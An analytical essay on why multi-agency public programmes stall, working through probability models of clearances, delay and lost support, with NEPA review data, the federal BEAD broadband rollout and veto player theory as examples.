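Counting clearances leaves out what each agency has to do after it agrees, and how much that work depends on the other agencies. This omission affects many programmes. O'Toole cites an analysis of federal statutes which found that the great majority of new or substantially revised US programmes involve more than one organisation or sector, and that much the same was true a generation earlier.

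O'Toole and Montjoy (1984), in *Interorganizational Policy Implementation*, attribute part of the trouble in such programmes to a lack of attention to coordination and of incentives for it. How much coordination a programme needs depends on how it is arranged. Organisation theorists commonly distinguish sequential, pooled and reciprocal interdependence.

In a sequence, each agency can't start until the previous one has finished. For example, one office reviews a site, then another releases the grant, and then a third hires the builder. This arrangement is closest to Pressman and Wildavsky's formula, because a failure at any step stops all the later ones. Each added agency lowers the chance that the work reaches the last one.

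Agencies with pooled interdependence work separately towards the same goal. Suppose ten city health departments each run a vaccination clinic, and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of getting it open. All ten clinics open only 11 per cent of the time, but on average eight do, and at least seven do 88 per cent of the time. Adding an eleventh department would make complete success less likely but would increase the number of people vaccinated. An adviser who judged the programme by its chance of complete success would wrongly recommend leaving that department out.

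In reciprocal interdependence, agencies must keep adjusting to each other. The EDA, the Port and World Airways had to do this because a change in the cost of the hangar affected what the EDA could demand on hiring, and a change in the hiring terms affected how much risk the airline would accept. The number of relationships then grows much faster than the number of agencies, from ten pairs among five agencies to 45 among ten. If every pair needs a working understanding, and each has a 99 per cent chance of reaching one, ten agencies succeed 64 per cent of the time. Ten agencies acting in sequence, each with a 99 per cent chance, would succeed 90 per cent of the time.

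That comparison is a little unfair to reciprocal arrangements. Agencies that deal with each other constantly have more chances to notice problems and more favours to exchange, so they may find persistence and packaging easier than strangers would. Alexander may have partly had this in mind when he suggested that success could require organisations to depend on one another.

A common remedy is to set up a unit to coordinate the others. O'Toole and Montjoy think such units might reduce the problem, but warn that they might also fragment the structure further. If ten agencies must all deal with each other, and each of the 45 relationships has a 99 per cent chance of working, the chance that all of them work is 64 per cent. If the agencies deal only with a coordinator, there are just ten relationships and the chance rises to 90 per cent. If the coordinator lacks the authority to settle anything,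 the agencies have to deal with it as well as each other, which makes 55 relationships and lowers the chance to 58 per cent. The EDA's own task force for Oakland seems to have been closer to this last case, as it had plenty of energy but could not commit the agency's Washington staff, let alone the Port or the airline.

Many failures would remain even with better coordination. For their earlier study, Montjoy and O'Toole sampled 191 reports by the General Accounting Office, the auditor of the US Congress, which was then producing about 1,100 a year. They found 58 relevant cases with enough information and identified 79 separate problems in them. Of these, 20 were problems between organisations and 35 were problems of impact, in which the trouble lay in the policy's effect on its target. Their example of an impact problem is a highway programme that builds its roads properly but does not ease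 traffic.

These figures describe what the auditors chose to examine and report, so they do not show how often programmes fail. They do suggest that about a quarter of the problems were between organisations, far fewer than the problems of impact. Retries and packages can help to get a highway built, but they cannot fix a problem of impact, such as a finished highway that does not reduce traffic.

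Agencies also have trouble doing their own part. Montjoy and O'Toole concluded that the surest way to avoid problems inside an agency is to give it specific instructions and enough new resources. Vague instructions leave the agency's leaders free to read their existing aims into the new policy. Specific instructions without money compete with the agency's existing duties, and officials with more duties than they can perform have to choose among them. Auditors found, for example, that the federal housing department was not requiring environmental impact statements for many projects that apparently needed them. Staff explained that providing decent homes would normally outweigh any environmental harm. An agency that approves a programme at the start may therefore still not do the work, so counting clearances can make a programme look safer than it is.

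### Backup routes

When a programme depends on one agency doing its part, a second agency that could do the same job offers some protection. In a 1969 article, the political scientist Martin Landau used ideas from engineering to argue that such duplication can make a system more reliable than any of its parts. Administrative reformers had usually treated overlapping agencies as waste.

If k agencies can each do a job, each succeeds independently with probability p, and one success is enough, the job gets done with probability

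1 − (1 − p)^k

If one agency has an 80 per cent chance of success, the risk of failure is 20 per cent. The risk that two such agencies both fail is 4 per cent, and the risk that three all fail is less than 1 per cent. The formula assumes independence, as it does for repeated requests, but the assumption is more plausible here because a different agency has different staff and may not share the objections of the one that refused. Two agencies can also work at the same time, whereas a second request has to wait for the answer to the first.

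Backups at each step improve a plan's chances more than a second complete plan does. With five clearances at 90 per cent each, the Oakland training plan has a 59 per cent chance of surviving. Adding a second complete plan, also with five clearances, would raise the chance that at least one survives to 83 per cent. Using the five extra clearances as backups instead, one for each step of the original plan, would raise the chance to 95 per cent. Two complete plans are both lost if each meets a single refusal at any step, whereas a programme with backups at each step fails only if both agencies refuse at the same step.

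With 70 clearances at p = 0.95, a second complete programme raises the chance of success from 3 to 5 per cent, while a backup for every clearance raises it to 84 per cent. But the backups bring that benefit only if they are interchangeable with the originals. If replacing one training college with another also means changing the employer, the curriculum and the source of funds, the second college is part of a separate programme.

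Backups also work much better for services than for permissions. The EDA could in principle have looked for another organisation to teach aircraft maintenance. But if the law or the funding terms required HEW's consent to a plan, nobody else's consent could have replaced it. Many of the clearances that stop programmes are legal requirements like this, and the only backup is a plan that does not need the clearance, as a wage subsidy might have been in Oakland.

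Adding more bodies that can refuse a plan makes it less likely to be carried out, unlike adding more bodies that can do the work, but it can also prevent mistakes. Suppose a reviewer catches 90 per cent of unsafe plans and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of safe ones. Requiring approval from two such reviewers, working independently, cuts the share of unsafe plans that get through from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, but raises the share of safe plans rejected from 5 per cent to nearly 10 per cent. Some of the approvals that Pressman and Wildavsky counted as obstacles protected public money, and a programme that bypassed them would have lost that protection.

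Even where duplication is possible, each extra copy is worth less than the one before. If a training programme costs $1 million and has an 80 per cent chance of working, a second one costs another $1 million and raises the chance by 16 percentage points. A third costs the same and adds about three. Paying for the second programme only if the first fails would cut its expected cost to $200,000, but then the trainees would have to wait. Backups that depend on the same budget or minister may also fail together. If there is a 10 per cent chance that Congress will cut off funding for all the programmes, adding more of them cannot raise the chance of success above 90 per cent.

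Spare capacity is also hard to fund because agencies have good reason to hide it. Montjoy and O'Toole assume that agencies either lack spare resources or choose not to reveal them, citing Wildavsky's own research on budgeting for the second possibility. If an agency told a budget committee that it had a second team of trainers in case the first failed, the committee would probably ask why it needed two.

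## How approvals add delay and delay becomes failure

Most refusals come with conditions, although HEW's veto of the Oakland training plan was final. An applicant who keeps asking will therefore get most approvals eventually, and the main loss will be time. The dispute over the Oakland hangar alone took three years.

### What makes an approval slow

Besides multiplying probabilities, Pressman and Wildavsky modelled delay. In their model, a programme takes longer when it has more decision points and when more participants must agree at each one. How long a participant takes depends on whether it supports or opposes the programme, how strongly, and what resources it commits. A strong supporter with staff to spare may answer within days, but a mild supporter may be almost as slow as an opponent because it does more urgent work first. More resources make a supporter faster but an opponent slower,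 since an opponent with good lawyers can hold a programme up for years.

Whether a participant supports or opposes a project therefore predicts little on its own. The EDA and World Airways both favoured the hangar, but each was keen on one part of the deal and reluctant about another.

All of this concerns what participants want and what resources they have. Boulay (1981), in *Local Implementation of Public Policy*, added what they know. After observing programmes in middle-sized cities, he suggested that delay also depends on the "decision environment". Officials who lack information or expertise have trouble working out what a programme would do, so they take longer to decide. This was a hypothesis, but the distinction is useful because better advice could shorten this kind of delay. It would do much less about delay caused by a participant who understands a proposal and dislikes it, as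 World Airways did with the clause for taking money back.

Some delay has little to do with preferences or knowledge. According to Streetsblog USA's *Are Environmental Reviews to Blame for Infrastructure Project Delays* (2011), Peter DeFazio, then a congressman from Oregon, described a project that faced a four-to-six-week wait because one official had gone on vacation. That delay could be fixed without waiving an environmental law.

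### Seventy approvals in weeks

Suppose an agency takes t weeks to answer each request, and says yes with probability p. An applicant who keeps asking needs 1/p attempts on average, so n clearances in sequence take

T = n × t / p

If each attempt takes three weeks and succeeds with probability p = 0.95, Oakland's 70 clearances take about 221 weeks (70 × 3 / 0.95), or four and a quarter years. Oakland had waited four and a half years by the autumn of 1970. The match is partly luck, because three weeks is an assumption, and two weeks would give about 147.

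When every refusal was final, the same 70 clearances at p = 0.95 gave a 3 per cent chance of success. Here refused requests can be retried, so the programme always succeeds if it can wait long enough, and p has little effect on the delay. Raising p from 0.95 to 0.99 saves nine weeks, whereas cutting the time per attempt from three weeks to two saves 74. Officials who can wait out refusals should therefore worry more about how long each answer takes than about the chance of a refusal.

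They can also ask several agencies at once. Suppose they arrange the 70 clearances in seven stages, with ten simultaneous requests in each, and nobody refuses. If every answer took exactly three weeks, all the clearances would take 21 weeks. Real response times vary, and are often modelled with an exponential distribution, in which most answers come quickly and a few take very long. With an average of three weeks, 63 per cent arrive within three weeks and 5 per cent take more than nine. The model also implies that a request that has already waited a month can expect to wait as much longer as a new one.

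Each stage then lasts until its slowest member replies. With ten requests pending, the first answer comes after 3/10 of a week on average, the next after a further 3/9, and so on until only one request remains, which takes another three weeks. The average length of a stage is

3 × (1/10 + 1/9 + … + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 8.8 weeks

and seven stages take about 62 weeks. That is much better than 221, but nearly three times as long as the 21 weeks that the average answer would suggest.

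| Arrangement of the 70 clearances | Average time, no refusals | Average time, 5 per cent refusals |
|---|---|---|
| One after another | 210 weeks | 221 weeks |
| Seven stages of ten | 62 weeks | 65 weeks |
| All at once | 14 weeks | 15 weeks |

A single slow office can account for most of a stage's length. If one of the ten averages twelve weeks instead of three, the stage lasts 14.7 weeks instead of 8.8. Making the other nine answer instantly would then save less than three weeks. Speeding up the typical reviewer may therefore barely change when the work finishes.

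Officials can't always use the faster arrangements. An environmental reviewer can't assess a site that nobody has chosen, and a bank won't lend against a permit that doesn't exist yet. Reviewers who work at the same time may also be reading different drafts, so a change made to satisfy one can reopen the question for the rest.

### Losing support while waiting

The 221-week programme succeeds only if everyone who agreed at the start still agrees at the end. O'Toole quotes Pressman and Wildavsky on this point: "Agreements had to be maintained after they were reached." A sponsor may retire, or a company may find another site. Suppose that each year a programme has a probability h of losing the support it needs. The chance that its support lasts for T years is

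(1 − h)^T

The next table applies this to two of the arrangements above, allowing for refusals and ignoring variation around the average times.

| Yearly chance of losing support | Survives 221 weeks | Survives 65 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 80 per cent | 94 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 64 per cent | 88 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 39 per cent | 76 per cent |
| 30 per cent | 22 per cent | 64 per cent |

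The multiplicative model also applies to delay. If support has a 20 per cent chance of being lost each year, it has a 98.7 per cent chance of lasting through one clearance of about three weeks, and about a 40 per cent chance of lasting through 70 in a row. A long sequence can therefore fail more often than not even if every agency eventually says yes. This risk depends on elapsed time rather than the number of approvals, so asking agencies simultaneously reduces it. Doing so would not reduce the risk from refusals that are final.

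A constant yearly risk is a poor model of politics because many political changes come on known dates. A US presidential term lasts about 209 weeks, so a 221-week programme cannot fit between two inaugurations. A 65-week programme that starts at a random point in a term has a 31 per cent chance of still being under way at the next inauguration. An official who can choose the starting date can reduce that chance to nearly zero.

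A new government may keep a programme and change its terms, which sends the participants back to steps they had finished. If every loss of support means starting again from the beginning, the average time to completion is

(e^(λT) − 1) / λ

where T is the time needed without interruptions and λ is their yearly rate, which is 0.223 for a 20 per cent yearly risk. The 221-week programme would then take about seven years on average, while the 65-week programme would take less than a year and a half. Most real restarts are only partial, so these figures are upper limits for that level of risk.

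Prices also rise in the meantime. If construction costs go up by 5 per cent a year, a building costs 23 per cent more after 221 weeks. Somebody then has to approve extra money or a smaller building, which takes more time. The Port's request over the hangar's cost overrun was a clearance of this kind. If each year of waiting adds four clearances that each take as long as the others, the 221 weeks become 292. With 17 or more a year, new clearances arrive faster than officials can settle them and the programme never finishes.

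The problem may also change during the delay. In Oakland, unemployment fell among women and rose among men before the city had a hangar. A plan that suited the first year may serve the wrong people by the fifth, even if every participant has done what it promised.

### How long environmental reviews take

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) provides some of the best official data on how long one kind of clearance takes. It requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their actions before they act, including when they fund or permit someone else's project. The environmental group CATF (2026) describes several levels of review, the simplest of which takes days or weeks. An environmental assessment, for actions that have no foreseeable significant effect or whose significance is unknown, must by law be finished within one year. An environmental impact statement,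 for actions with significant effects, must be finished within two years, or three if the action is extraordinarily complex.

The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees the law, timed 1,903 impact statements finished between 2010 and 2024. Its *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) gives a median of 2.2 years for those finished in 2024, down from 3.6 years in 2019. Agencies completed 41 per cent of the 2024 statements within two years, compared with 24 per cent in 2019. The 2024 median is as long as 38 of the three-week clearances in the worked example.

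About 99 per cent of NEPA reviews end at a lower level than an environmental impact statement. Environmental assessments that the Department of Transportation began and completed between 2021 and 2023 took 9.6 months on average. Agencies finished 118 of the 1,903 impact statements within a year, while 15 took between 13 and 14 years. A planner who allows only for the median time will badly underestimate how long the most troublesome projects take.

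The council measures the time from the public notice that an agency intends to prepare a statement to the release of the final statement. An agency can therefore shorten its measured time by doing more of the work before it publishes the notice. The formal decision comes a median of 2.8 months after the final statement, although the council's rules required a wait of only 30 days.

The council also left out statements that agencies withdrew or cancelled. If a developer gives up in the fourth year of a review, the project disappears from the data instead of counting as a long delay. And because the council sorts statements by the year they were finished, a review that began in 2012 and is still going does not appear. The figures cover only completed reviews, so they cannot show how often delay ended a project. The council itself recommends survival analysis, a statistical method that follows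 every review begun in a given year, finished or not.

Congress set the deadlines in 2023. An agency may extend a deadline only by as much time as it needs to finish, and the head of the agency must report missed deadlines to two congressional committees every year, according to the Council on Environmental Quality's summary of the law. By January 2025 the two-year limit had been in force for less than two years, and many of the statements finished in 2024 had begun before it took effect. The limit therefore cannot explain most of the fall in the median since 2019.

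### What holds the reviews up

The Pacific Legal Foundation (2025), a law firm that campaigns against regulation, blames litigants, courts and agencies for turning a procedural law into a means of blocking useful projects. It cites an average of 4.5 years per impact statement between 2010 and 2018. That is the correct mean time to the formal decision, but the median was 3.5 years, and the median time to the final statement was 3.2 years. A few extremely long reviews raised the mean. Somebody choosing where to build may reasonably care about the risk of such a review, but 4.5 years is a poor description of the typical case.

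The Center for Progressive Reform, a think tank that favours stronger regulation, replies that environmental reviews are "rarely the primary cause of delay" over the whole life of a project. It cites a 2011 report by the Congressional Research Service, which found little data showing that NEPA contributed significantly to delays.

The two sides disagree partly about what would happen if the review were faster. Suppose a road needs two years of environmental review and four years to find funding. If both happen at once, abolishing the review would not open the road any sooner. If nobody will commit money until the review is over, the review adds two years. A reader cannot tell from a review's length which case applies, and the council's report does not try to identify causes. It notes that work on a statement can stop because of the agency, the applicant, Congress or a local controversy, and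 that agencies have not consistently recorded such pauses.

*An Evaluation of ODOT's Environmental Streamlining Efforts* (2005) used project files and interviews to study 12 Oregon Department of Transportation highway projects. The two leading reasons for delay were design changes and concerns from citizens and property owners. Problems with communication, staffing and funding came next. Purely environmental matters, such as endangered species or wetlands, delayed a third of the projects or fewer.

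Twelve old projects from one state are limited evidence, and the categories overlap. Engineers sometimes changed a design because the review had found a problem with it, so the review caused some of the delay attributed to the leading cause, design changes. Still, Pressman and Wildavsky's account fits the files better than either campaign's does. Most of these delays came from several parties with ordinary concerns and from understaffed offices.

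### The federal broadband programme

In November 2021 Congress gave $42.45 billion to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD) to extend fast internet to places that lack it. The Department of Commerce, which ran the Oakland programme through the EDA, runs BEAD through another of its agencies, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). The NTIA gives the money to 50 states, five territories and Washington, D.C., which pass it on to internet providers.

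Each of the 56 governments has to take a long series of steps. Officials use coverage data from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to work out which homes and businesses qualify, and providers and others can challenge the list. The state then invites bids, chooses the providers and sends NTIA a final proposal. After NTIA approves it, the state still has to sign a contract with each provider (Hearn, *NTIA Roth's Celebrates Major Policy Victory*, 2026). *Building BEAD* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) also lists permits among the steps left before construction.

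Some states already had approved final proposals when the presidency changed hands in January 2025. That summer the new Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, issued guidance that ended the programme's preference for fibre-optic cable. Quinlan (2026), in *All states and territories secure approvals from NTIA on BEAD final proposals*, reports that every state, including those with approved proposals, had to revise its final proposal and choose its providers again in a new bidding round. BEAD kept its money and its general aim, but the government no longer supported its original terms.

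Many states responded by including more satellite and fixed wireless service, which reaches homes by radio. Then new coverage data showed fewer eligible locations across the country, and in July 2026 NTIA told states to revise their satellite awards. Quinlan had warned in an earlier headline that states might have to cut a third of them. By then the first lists were years old, and a state that had chosen its providers correctly on the old data could be paying to serve places that no longer qualified.

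NTIA approved California's proposal that month and announced the last approval, for Illinois, on August 25, 2026, 249 weeks after Congress supplied the money. The Illinois plan gives $831 million to reach nearly 143,000 locations, about $5,800 each, and 68 per cent of them will get fibre. It leaves more than $169 million unspent, and NTIA had not yet told states what they could do with leftover money. In September it said that further guidance was not coming soon (Neenan, 2026, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*).

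NTIA says the 2025 changes sped up the programme, and critics say they slowed it down. The changes did delay the paperwork in states that already had an approved plan, because those states had to choose providers and seek approval again. The effect on households is harder to judge. Some homes may get service sooner by satellite than they would have under the fibre plan, because a satellite company does not have to dig a trench to every house, though the quality may differ. Settling the argument would require knowing when each home would have been connected under the old rules.

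The states did not have to wait for each other, which limited the damage. Around the time of the Illinois approval, Michigan signed 17 agreements covering roughly 200,000 locations, with nearly $1.5 billion of public and private investment (Casper, 2026, *Michigan Signs 17 Subgrants Under Federal Broadband Program*). By early September, Michigan, Hawaii, Virginia and California were among many states already building (Clark, 2026, *All 56 Federal Broadband Plans Approved. Construction Comes Next*). If BEAD had been one national project that could start only when all 56 plans were ready, the others would have had to wait for Illinois.

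Other states were still signing contracts. Washington signed seven in September, worth over $165 million and covering about 28,452 households (Longview Daily News, *Washington broadband office signs seven BEAD contracts*, 2026). New Mexico signed its first agreement only in late October (Krishnan, *New Mexico Signs First Federal BEAD Broadband Agreement*, 2026). BEAD had not failed by the end of 2026, and it was doing much better than the Oakland programme had at the same age. But five years after Congress funded it, some of its money was only just reaching the companies that would do the work.

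NTIA also decided to hold another bidding round for places the first awards had missed. On September 30 the broadband policy expert Carol Mattey said this funding could arrive in about nine months (Keith 2026, *BEAD Enters Cleanup Phase With More Broadband Gaps to Fill*). A week later NTIA was still waiting for new coverage data from the FCC and could not finish the list of eligible locations (Neenan 2026, *NTIA Still Finalizing Eligible Locations for New BEAD Round*). The states received their tentative lists on November 6. They then had about three months to hear and decide challenges, as part of a process expected to last nine months (Neenan 2026, *States Receive BEAD Cleanup Round Locations*), so the money was still nine months away more than five weeks after Mattey's estimate.

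## How bargaining over approvals changes the plan

A programme can get every approval it needs and still turn out differently from what its designers intended, because participants often agree in exchange for changes. BEAD got all 56 of its approvals, but with less fibre than many states had planned. In Oakland, the EDA got World Airways to sign a contract, which would count as a successful clearance, but it did so by giving up most of its power to reclaim the money.

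According to Najam's 1995 review, *Learning from the Literature on Policy Implementation*, some early scholars put this bargaining at the centre of the study of implementation. Bardach compared implementation to a set of loosely connected games, and told researchers to notice which players insist on changing the game before they will join it. In 1978, Martin Rein and Francine Rabinovitz described implementation as a circular process of negotiation. In their account, officials try to do what the law requires, what they can rationally defend and what the influential parties will agree to, and these often differ.

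The multiplicative model leaves out bargaining, because in it each participant can only approve or reject a fixed plan. A theory that political scientists developed mainly for legislatures describes bargaining better.

### What everyone will accept

A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. For an ordinary US law, the veto players are the House, the Senate and the President. The political scientist George Tsebelis introduced veto player theory to compare countries with very different constitutions. In *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995), he argued that change is harder when there are more veto players, when their views are further apart, and when each is more united internally. A divided chamber can be easier to get agreement from than a united one, because different majorities within it may support different proposals.

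A small example shows how this works. Suppose a city requires developers to offer 10 per cent of new homes at below-market rents, and can change this figure only if the council, the mayor and a state housing agency all agree. The council's ideal figure is 16 per cent, the mayor's is 20 and the agency's is 24. Each prefers whichever figure is closer to its own ideal. The council will then accept anything from 10 to 22, because 22 is as far above 16 as 10 is below it. In general, if the status quo is s, a player with a higher ideal point x will accept anything from s up to

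2x − s

The mayor will therefore accept figures up to 30 and the agency up to 38, but only figures between 10 and 22 are acceptable to all three. The table shows what happens when their ideals move apart.

| Council's ideal | Mayor's ideal | Agency's ideal | Figures all three accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 20 | 24 | 10 to 22 |
| 12 | 20 | 28 | 10 to 14 |
| 8 | 20 | 32 | No change possible |

Every row has three players, whose ideals average 20 per cent. In the last row, the council wants to lower the figure and the others want to raise it, so they can't agree on any change.

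The mayor makes no difference in any row, because the mayor always accepts whatever the council and the agency both accept. Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed". Adding ten more officials with ideals between the council's and the agency's would not change which figures pass. In the multiplicative model, each of the ten would be a new risk. If each approval had a 95 per cent chance, going from three approvals to thirteen would cut the chance of success from 86 to 51 per cent.

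Distance has less effect in this example than the table might suggest. If the council stays at 16 and the agency moves from 24 to 40, the range remains 10 to 22, because the council was already setting the limit. When players disagree about two issues, as in most of the diagrams in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000), moving only the agency further away would usually narrow the range. The rule about absorbed players still holds with two or more issues if the extra player's ideal lies within the area enclosed by the others' ideals.

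In France, for example, some government decrees need the president's signature. This is no obstacle when the president belongs to the parliamentary majority, but President Mitterrand refused to sign decrees from a right-wing government that he opposed. The government then put the same measures through parliament as ordinary laws, which he could not block.

Absorption is probably less common among agencies than among political parties. A mayor in the middle on affordable housing may have an extreme view about parking, and a federal department often has a legal duty that no other participant shares, as HEW did in Oakland. An absorbed player can still cause delay.

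Under the theory, the same approvals can also produce different programmes, depending on who makes the offer. In the first row of the table, if the agency can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it will propose just under 22 per cent, which the council will barely accept. If the council makes the offer, it will propose 16 per cent, and the others will agree because they prefer that to 10. All three approve an increase in both cases, but the agency's version adds nearly twice as many affordable homes. A planner who had designed the programme around 24 per cent would get neither increase, because the council would reject it.

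Tsebelis uses the theory to explain why President Clinton's health plan failed in the 1990s although Congress later passed smaller changes. His diagram places the status quo between the policies that the President, the House and the Senate each prefer, so no large change can satisfy all three. Small changes remain possible because each chamber can assemble different majorities. The explanation is plausible, but he drew the diagram after the outcome was known.

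David Mayhew posed a harder test in 1991, when he found that the United States passed about as many important laws when different parties controlled the presidency and Congress as when one party controlled both. Tsebelis's theory seems to predict fewer, because the veto players are further apart. He replies that most important bills need 60 of the 100 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so they usually need support from both parties anyway. This is a reasonable answer, but it means that a researcher who reads only the formal list of veto players can easily misjudge where the obstacles are.

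### How requirements accumulate

Participants can also ask for additions to the plan, such as an extra study or a hiring rule. Suppose each of Oakland's 70 clearances had added a requirement that raised costs by 1 per cent. The programme would have passed every clearance, but the increases would have compounded to about double its cost. With a fixed budget of $23 million, it would have built about half of what the EDA announced. Each reviewer could fairly have said that their requirement was worth 1 per cent of the budget, but nobody would have been responsible for asking whether all 70 were worth half the programme.

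*Abundance* (2025), by the journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson, started a wide American debate about this problem. They argue that liberal governments have attached so many procedures and worthy aims to public projects that they build too little housing, transport and clean energy. Klein had earlier called this "everything-bagel liberalism", after the bagel with every topping. One of his examples was the CHIPS Act of 2022, which gave the Commerce Department $39 billion to subsidise semiconductor factories. The department required companies seeking more than $150 million to submit a plan for their workers' childcare.

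Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, defended the childcare rule when she introduced it in 2023. She said the factories would need many more workers than the industry could find unless more women took the jobs, and that many women could not take them without childcare. If she was right, the requirement helped get the chips made. A company short of workers would have its own reasons to offer childcare, so her argument does not quite show that the government had to require it. But critics still can't simply count the requirements and treat each one as a burden.

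Oakland shows how hard it can be to separate an added requirement from a programme's purpose. The EDA made the grant to create jobs for unemployed residents, and the hiring terms were meant to secure those jobs. But the dispute over the terms held up the hangar for years, which makes them look like the conditions Klein and Thompson complain about. If the EDA had dropped the terms in 1966, it would probably have got the hangar sooner, but it would have spent $10.6 million of public money on a building for an airline with no commitment to hire those residents.

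Veto player theory suggests a rough test for a condition that is not part of a programme's purpose, which is to ask whether the participant who wants it would rather have no programme than one without it. If so, removing the condition would lose that participant's approval. If not, officials could drop it and lose only whatever it achieves. The test is hard to apply because participants know this too, and someone who would settle for less has good reason to pretend otherwise.

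### Whether a changed plan has failed

Wildavsky later came to view changes to a plan more favourably. *Implementation as Evolution* (1979), a chapter he wrote with Giandomenico Majone for the second edition of *Implementation*, treats a policy as a starting point that officials develop as they find out what circumstances allow. On this view, changes fit the plan to the world, and an agency that carried out its original instructions exactly might be doing its job badly.

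This is hard to reconcile with the first edition, where Pressman and Wildavsky wrote, "Implementation cannot succeed or fail without a goal against which to judge it." Hill and Hupe (2002), in *Implementing Public Policy*, quote the political scientist Jan-Erik Lane, who asked how anyone can judge results by a fixed set of objectives if the objectives and results keep changing each other.

There are practical reasons for letting plans change. Hudson, Hunter and Peckham point out in *Policy failure and the policy-implementation gap* (2019) that a measure that succeeds in one place does not routinely succeed in another, and that front-line staff usually know more about the difficulties than national policymakers. Luke Fowler argues in *Democratic Policy Implementation in an Ambiguous World* (2023) that officials sometimes have to depart from their instructions to do the job properly, because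 the instructions rest on assumptions about people's behaviour that may be wrong. *Evaluation and implementation*, an analysis of evaluation reports on two regeneration programmes, concludes that measuring progress against specific objectives is likely to be inconclusive or even counterproductive, since the policy will inevitably change.

Hupe also objects to the vocabulary. He and Hill argue that researchers who report an "implementation deficit" are making a value judgement, because they are comparing what happened with what somebody thought should happen. In *What Happens on the Ground*, Hupe complains that many researchers adopt the official goals as their standard. Calling local officials "deviant" or "non-compliant" then faults them before anyone has asked why they acted as they did. He prefers studies that start from the differences between localities and treat the official goals as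 one possible influence among several.

*Studying implementation beyond deficit analysis* (Hupe, Nangia and Hill, 2014) defends studying policies from the top, as long as researchers recognise that a policy may serve conflicting values and that people go on bargaining over its content while they carry it out. Its example is a British policy on educational inclusion. *Why is health improvement policy so difficult to secure?* applies a related criticism to campaigns that ask every government department to consider health. Researchers often describe the disappointing results as a temporary "implementation gap", but these results may be a routine consequence of governing through a complex system.

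Hupe is right that a deficit depends on the choice of standard. But if people can change the goals afterwards to match the results, as the evolutionary view allows, no programme can fail. World Airways could truthfully say that the Oakland programme had evolved into a successful maintenance centre, but that wouldn't help the residents who never got jobs there. Calling that a failure is a value judgement, but the programme's announced purpose supports it.

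A more useful question is whose objectives a change has served. Wildavsky and Angela Browne wrote in 1983 that evaluators could find out which objectives a programme had achieved and whose they were. A single programme can serve some groups better than others. The GI Bill of 1944 helped American veterans get education and mortgages, and scholars generally regard it as a success. But Fowler notes that it relied on the states to decide who was eligible, which contributed to racial discrimination and low participation by women.

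It also matters why people changed the plan. Richard Matland's *Synthesizing the Implementation Literature* (1995) sorts the reasons by distinguishing ambiguity from conflict. A policy is ambiguous when its goals or methods are unclear. *A qualitative exploration of pharmacovigilance policy implementation in Jordan, Oman, and Kuwait* quotes his definition of conflict, which requires that more than one organisation sees the policy as relevant to its interests and that their views clash. The two are independent, since people can disagree about a clear rule or support a vague one. Each can be high or low, which gives four types of implementation.

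| Type | Ambiguity | Conflict | What mainly determines the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative | Low | Low | Resources |
| Political | Low | High | Power |
| Experimental | High | Low | Local people and conditions |
| Symbolic | High | High | Strength of local coalitions |

The evolutionary view fits experimental implementation best, where people broadly agree on what they want but don't yet know how to get it, so they can learn from differences between places. *Walking the tightrope* classes Sweden's national policy on evidence-based social care as experimental. Its goals and methods were vague and there was little conflict over solutions, so the results depended heavily on local politicians and resources. When conflict is high, a change to the plan is more likely to be a concession to someone powerful, so there is less reason to assume it is an improvement.

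Bargaining can also make a policy more ambiguous. Fowler observes that policymakers often leave controversial matters undefined to reach agreement. They get their approvals, but the disagreement returns when someone has to decide what the words mean.

American school desegregation shows how vague wording can delay a policy. In 1954 the Supreme Court ruled in *Brown v. Board of Education* that segregated public schools were unconstitutional. A second ruling in 1955 told states to integrate them "with all deliberate speed" but set no date. Southern states used the phrase to justify delay, and many had no substantial integration until the late 1960s, after further rulings on how to carry it out. Flexible timing might have helped school districts that accepted the aim and had practical problems to solve, but it also gave officials in states that rejected the aim a way to resist without openly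 defying the Court.

### When later steps depend on earlier ones

A change that is sensible on its own can ruin a later part of the plan. Suppose a city wants to move 4,000 homes, 40 on each of 100 streets, from gas heating to electric heat pumps. The city owns the gas network. In step 5 of its plan, the council makes the switch compulsory. In step 12, the city closes the gas main under each street, saving $20,000 per street a year. It intends to use the total savings of $2 million a year to repay the loan for the heat pumps.

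At step 5 some residents object. Many are elderly and don't want builders in their homes, so the council exempts 5 per cent of households, which seems a decent compromise. The measure passes and 95 per cent of homes switch. An evaluator who looked only at step 5 would call it a success.

But the city can't close a main while even one home on the street still uses it. If the exempt homes are scattered at random, the chance that a street of 40 has none is

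0.95^40 ≈ 0.13

The city can therefore close only about 13 of the 100 mains, and it saves about $260,000 a year instead of $2 million. Although it has converted nearly all the homes, it can't repay the loan. No agency refused anything, so the plan would count as a complete success under the multiplicative model.

The council could have avoided the problem by letting the exempt households keep their boilers on condition that they switched to bottled gas. They would still have escaped most of the building work, and the city could have closed all 100 mains. Bottled gas would probably have cost far less than the lost savings. But to choose this compromise, someone at the council's negotiation had to know what step 12 required. The people who negotiate an early step often work for a different organisation from those who carry out a later one, and may never have seen the later part of the plan.

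The EDA's concession to World Airways also caused harm later, when the airline weakened its hiring plan and the agency could do little about it.

Bargaining is more likely to break a long plan than a short one. If it changes one step in ten, and one in ten of those changes breaks something later on, a plan with 12 steps has an 89 per cent chance of avoiding any such break. A plan with 300 steps has only a 5 per cent chance, and would have three breaks on average. These rates are invented, and the real ones would depend on how much the designer has made the steps rely on one another. A plan that works if most homes on a street switch can survive many exemptions, although it may save less money than one that needs every home to switch.

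Officials can sometimes repair the damage by revising the remaining steps, perhaps with an adviser's help, but a revision may need a new round of approvals. *Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs* describes a common argument that countries with more veto players are better at committing to a policy and worse at adapting it. Rules that prevent a new government from abandoning a commitment can also prevent it from correcting a mistake.

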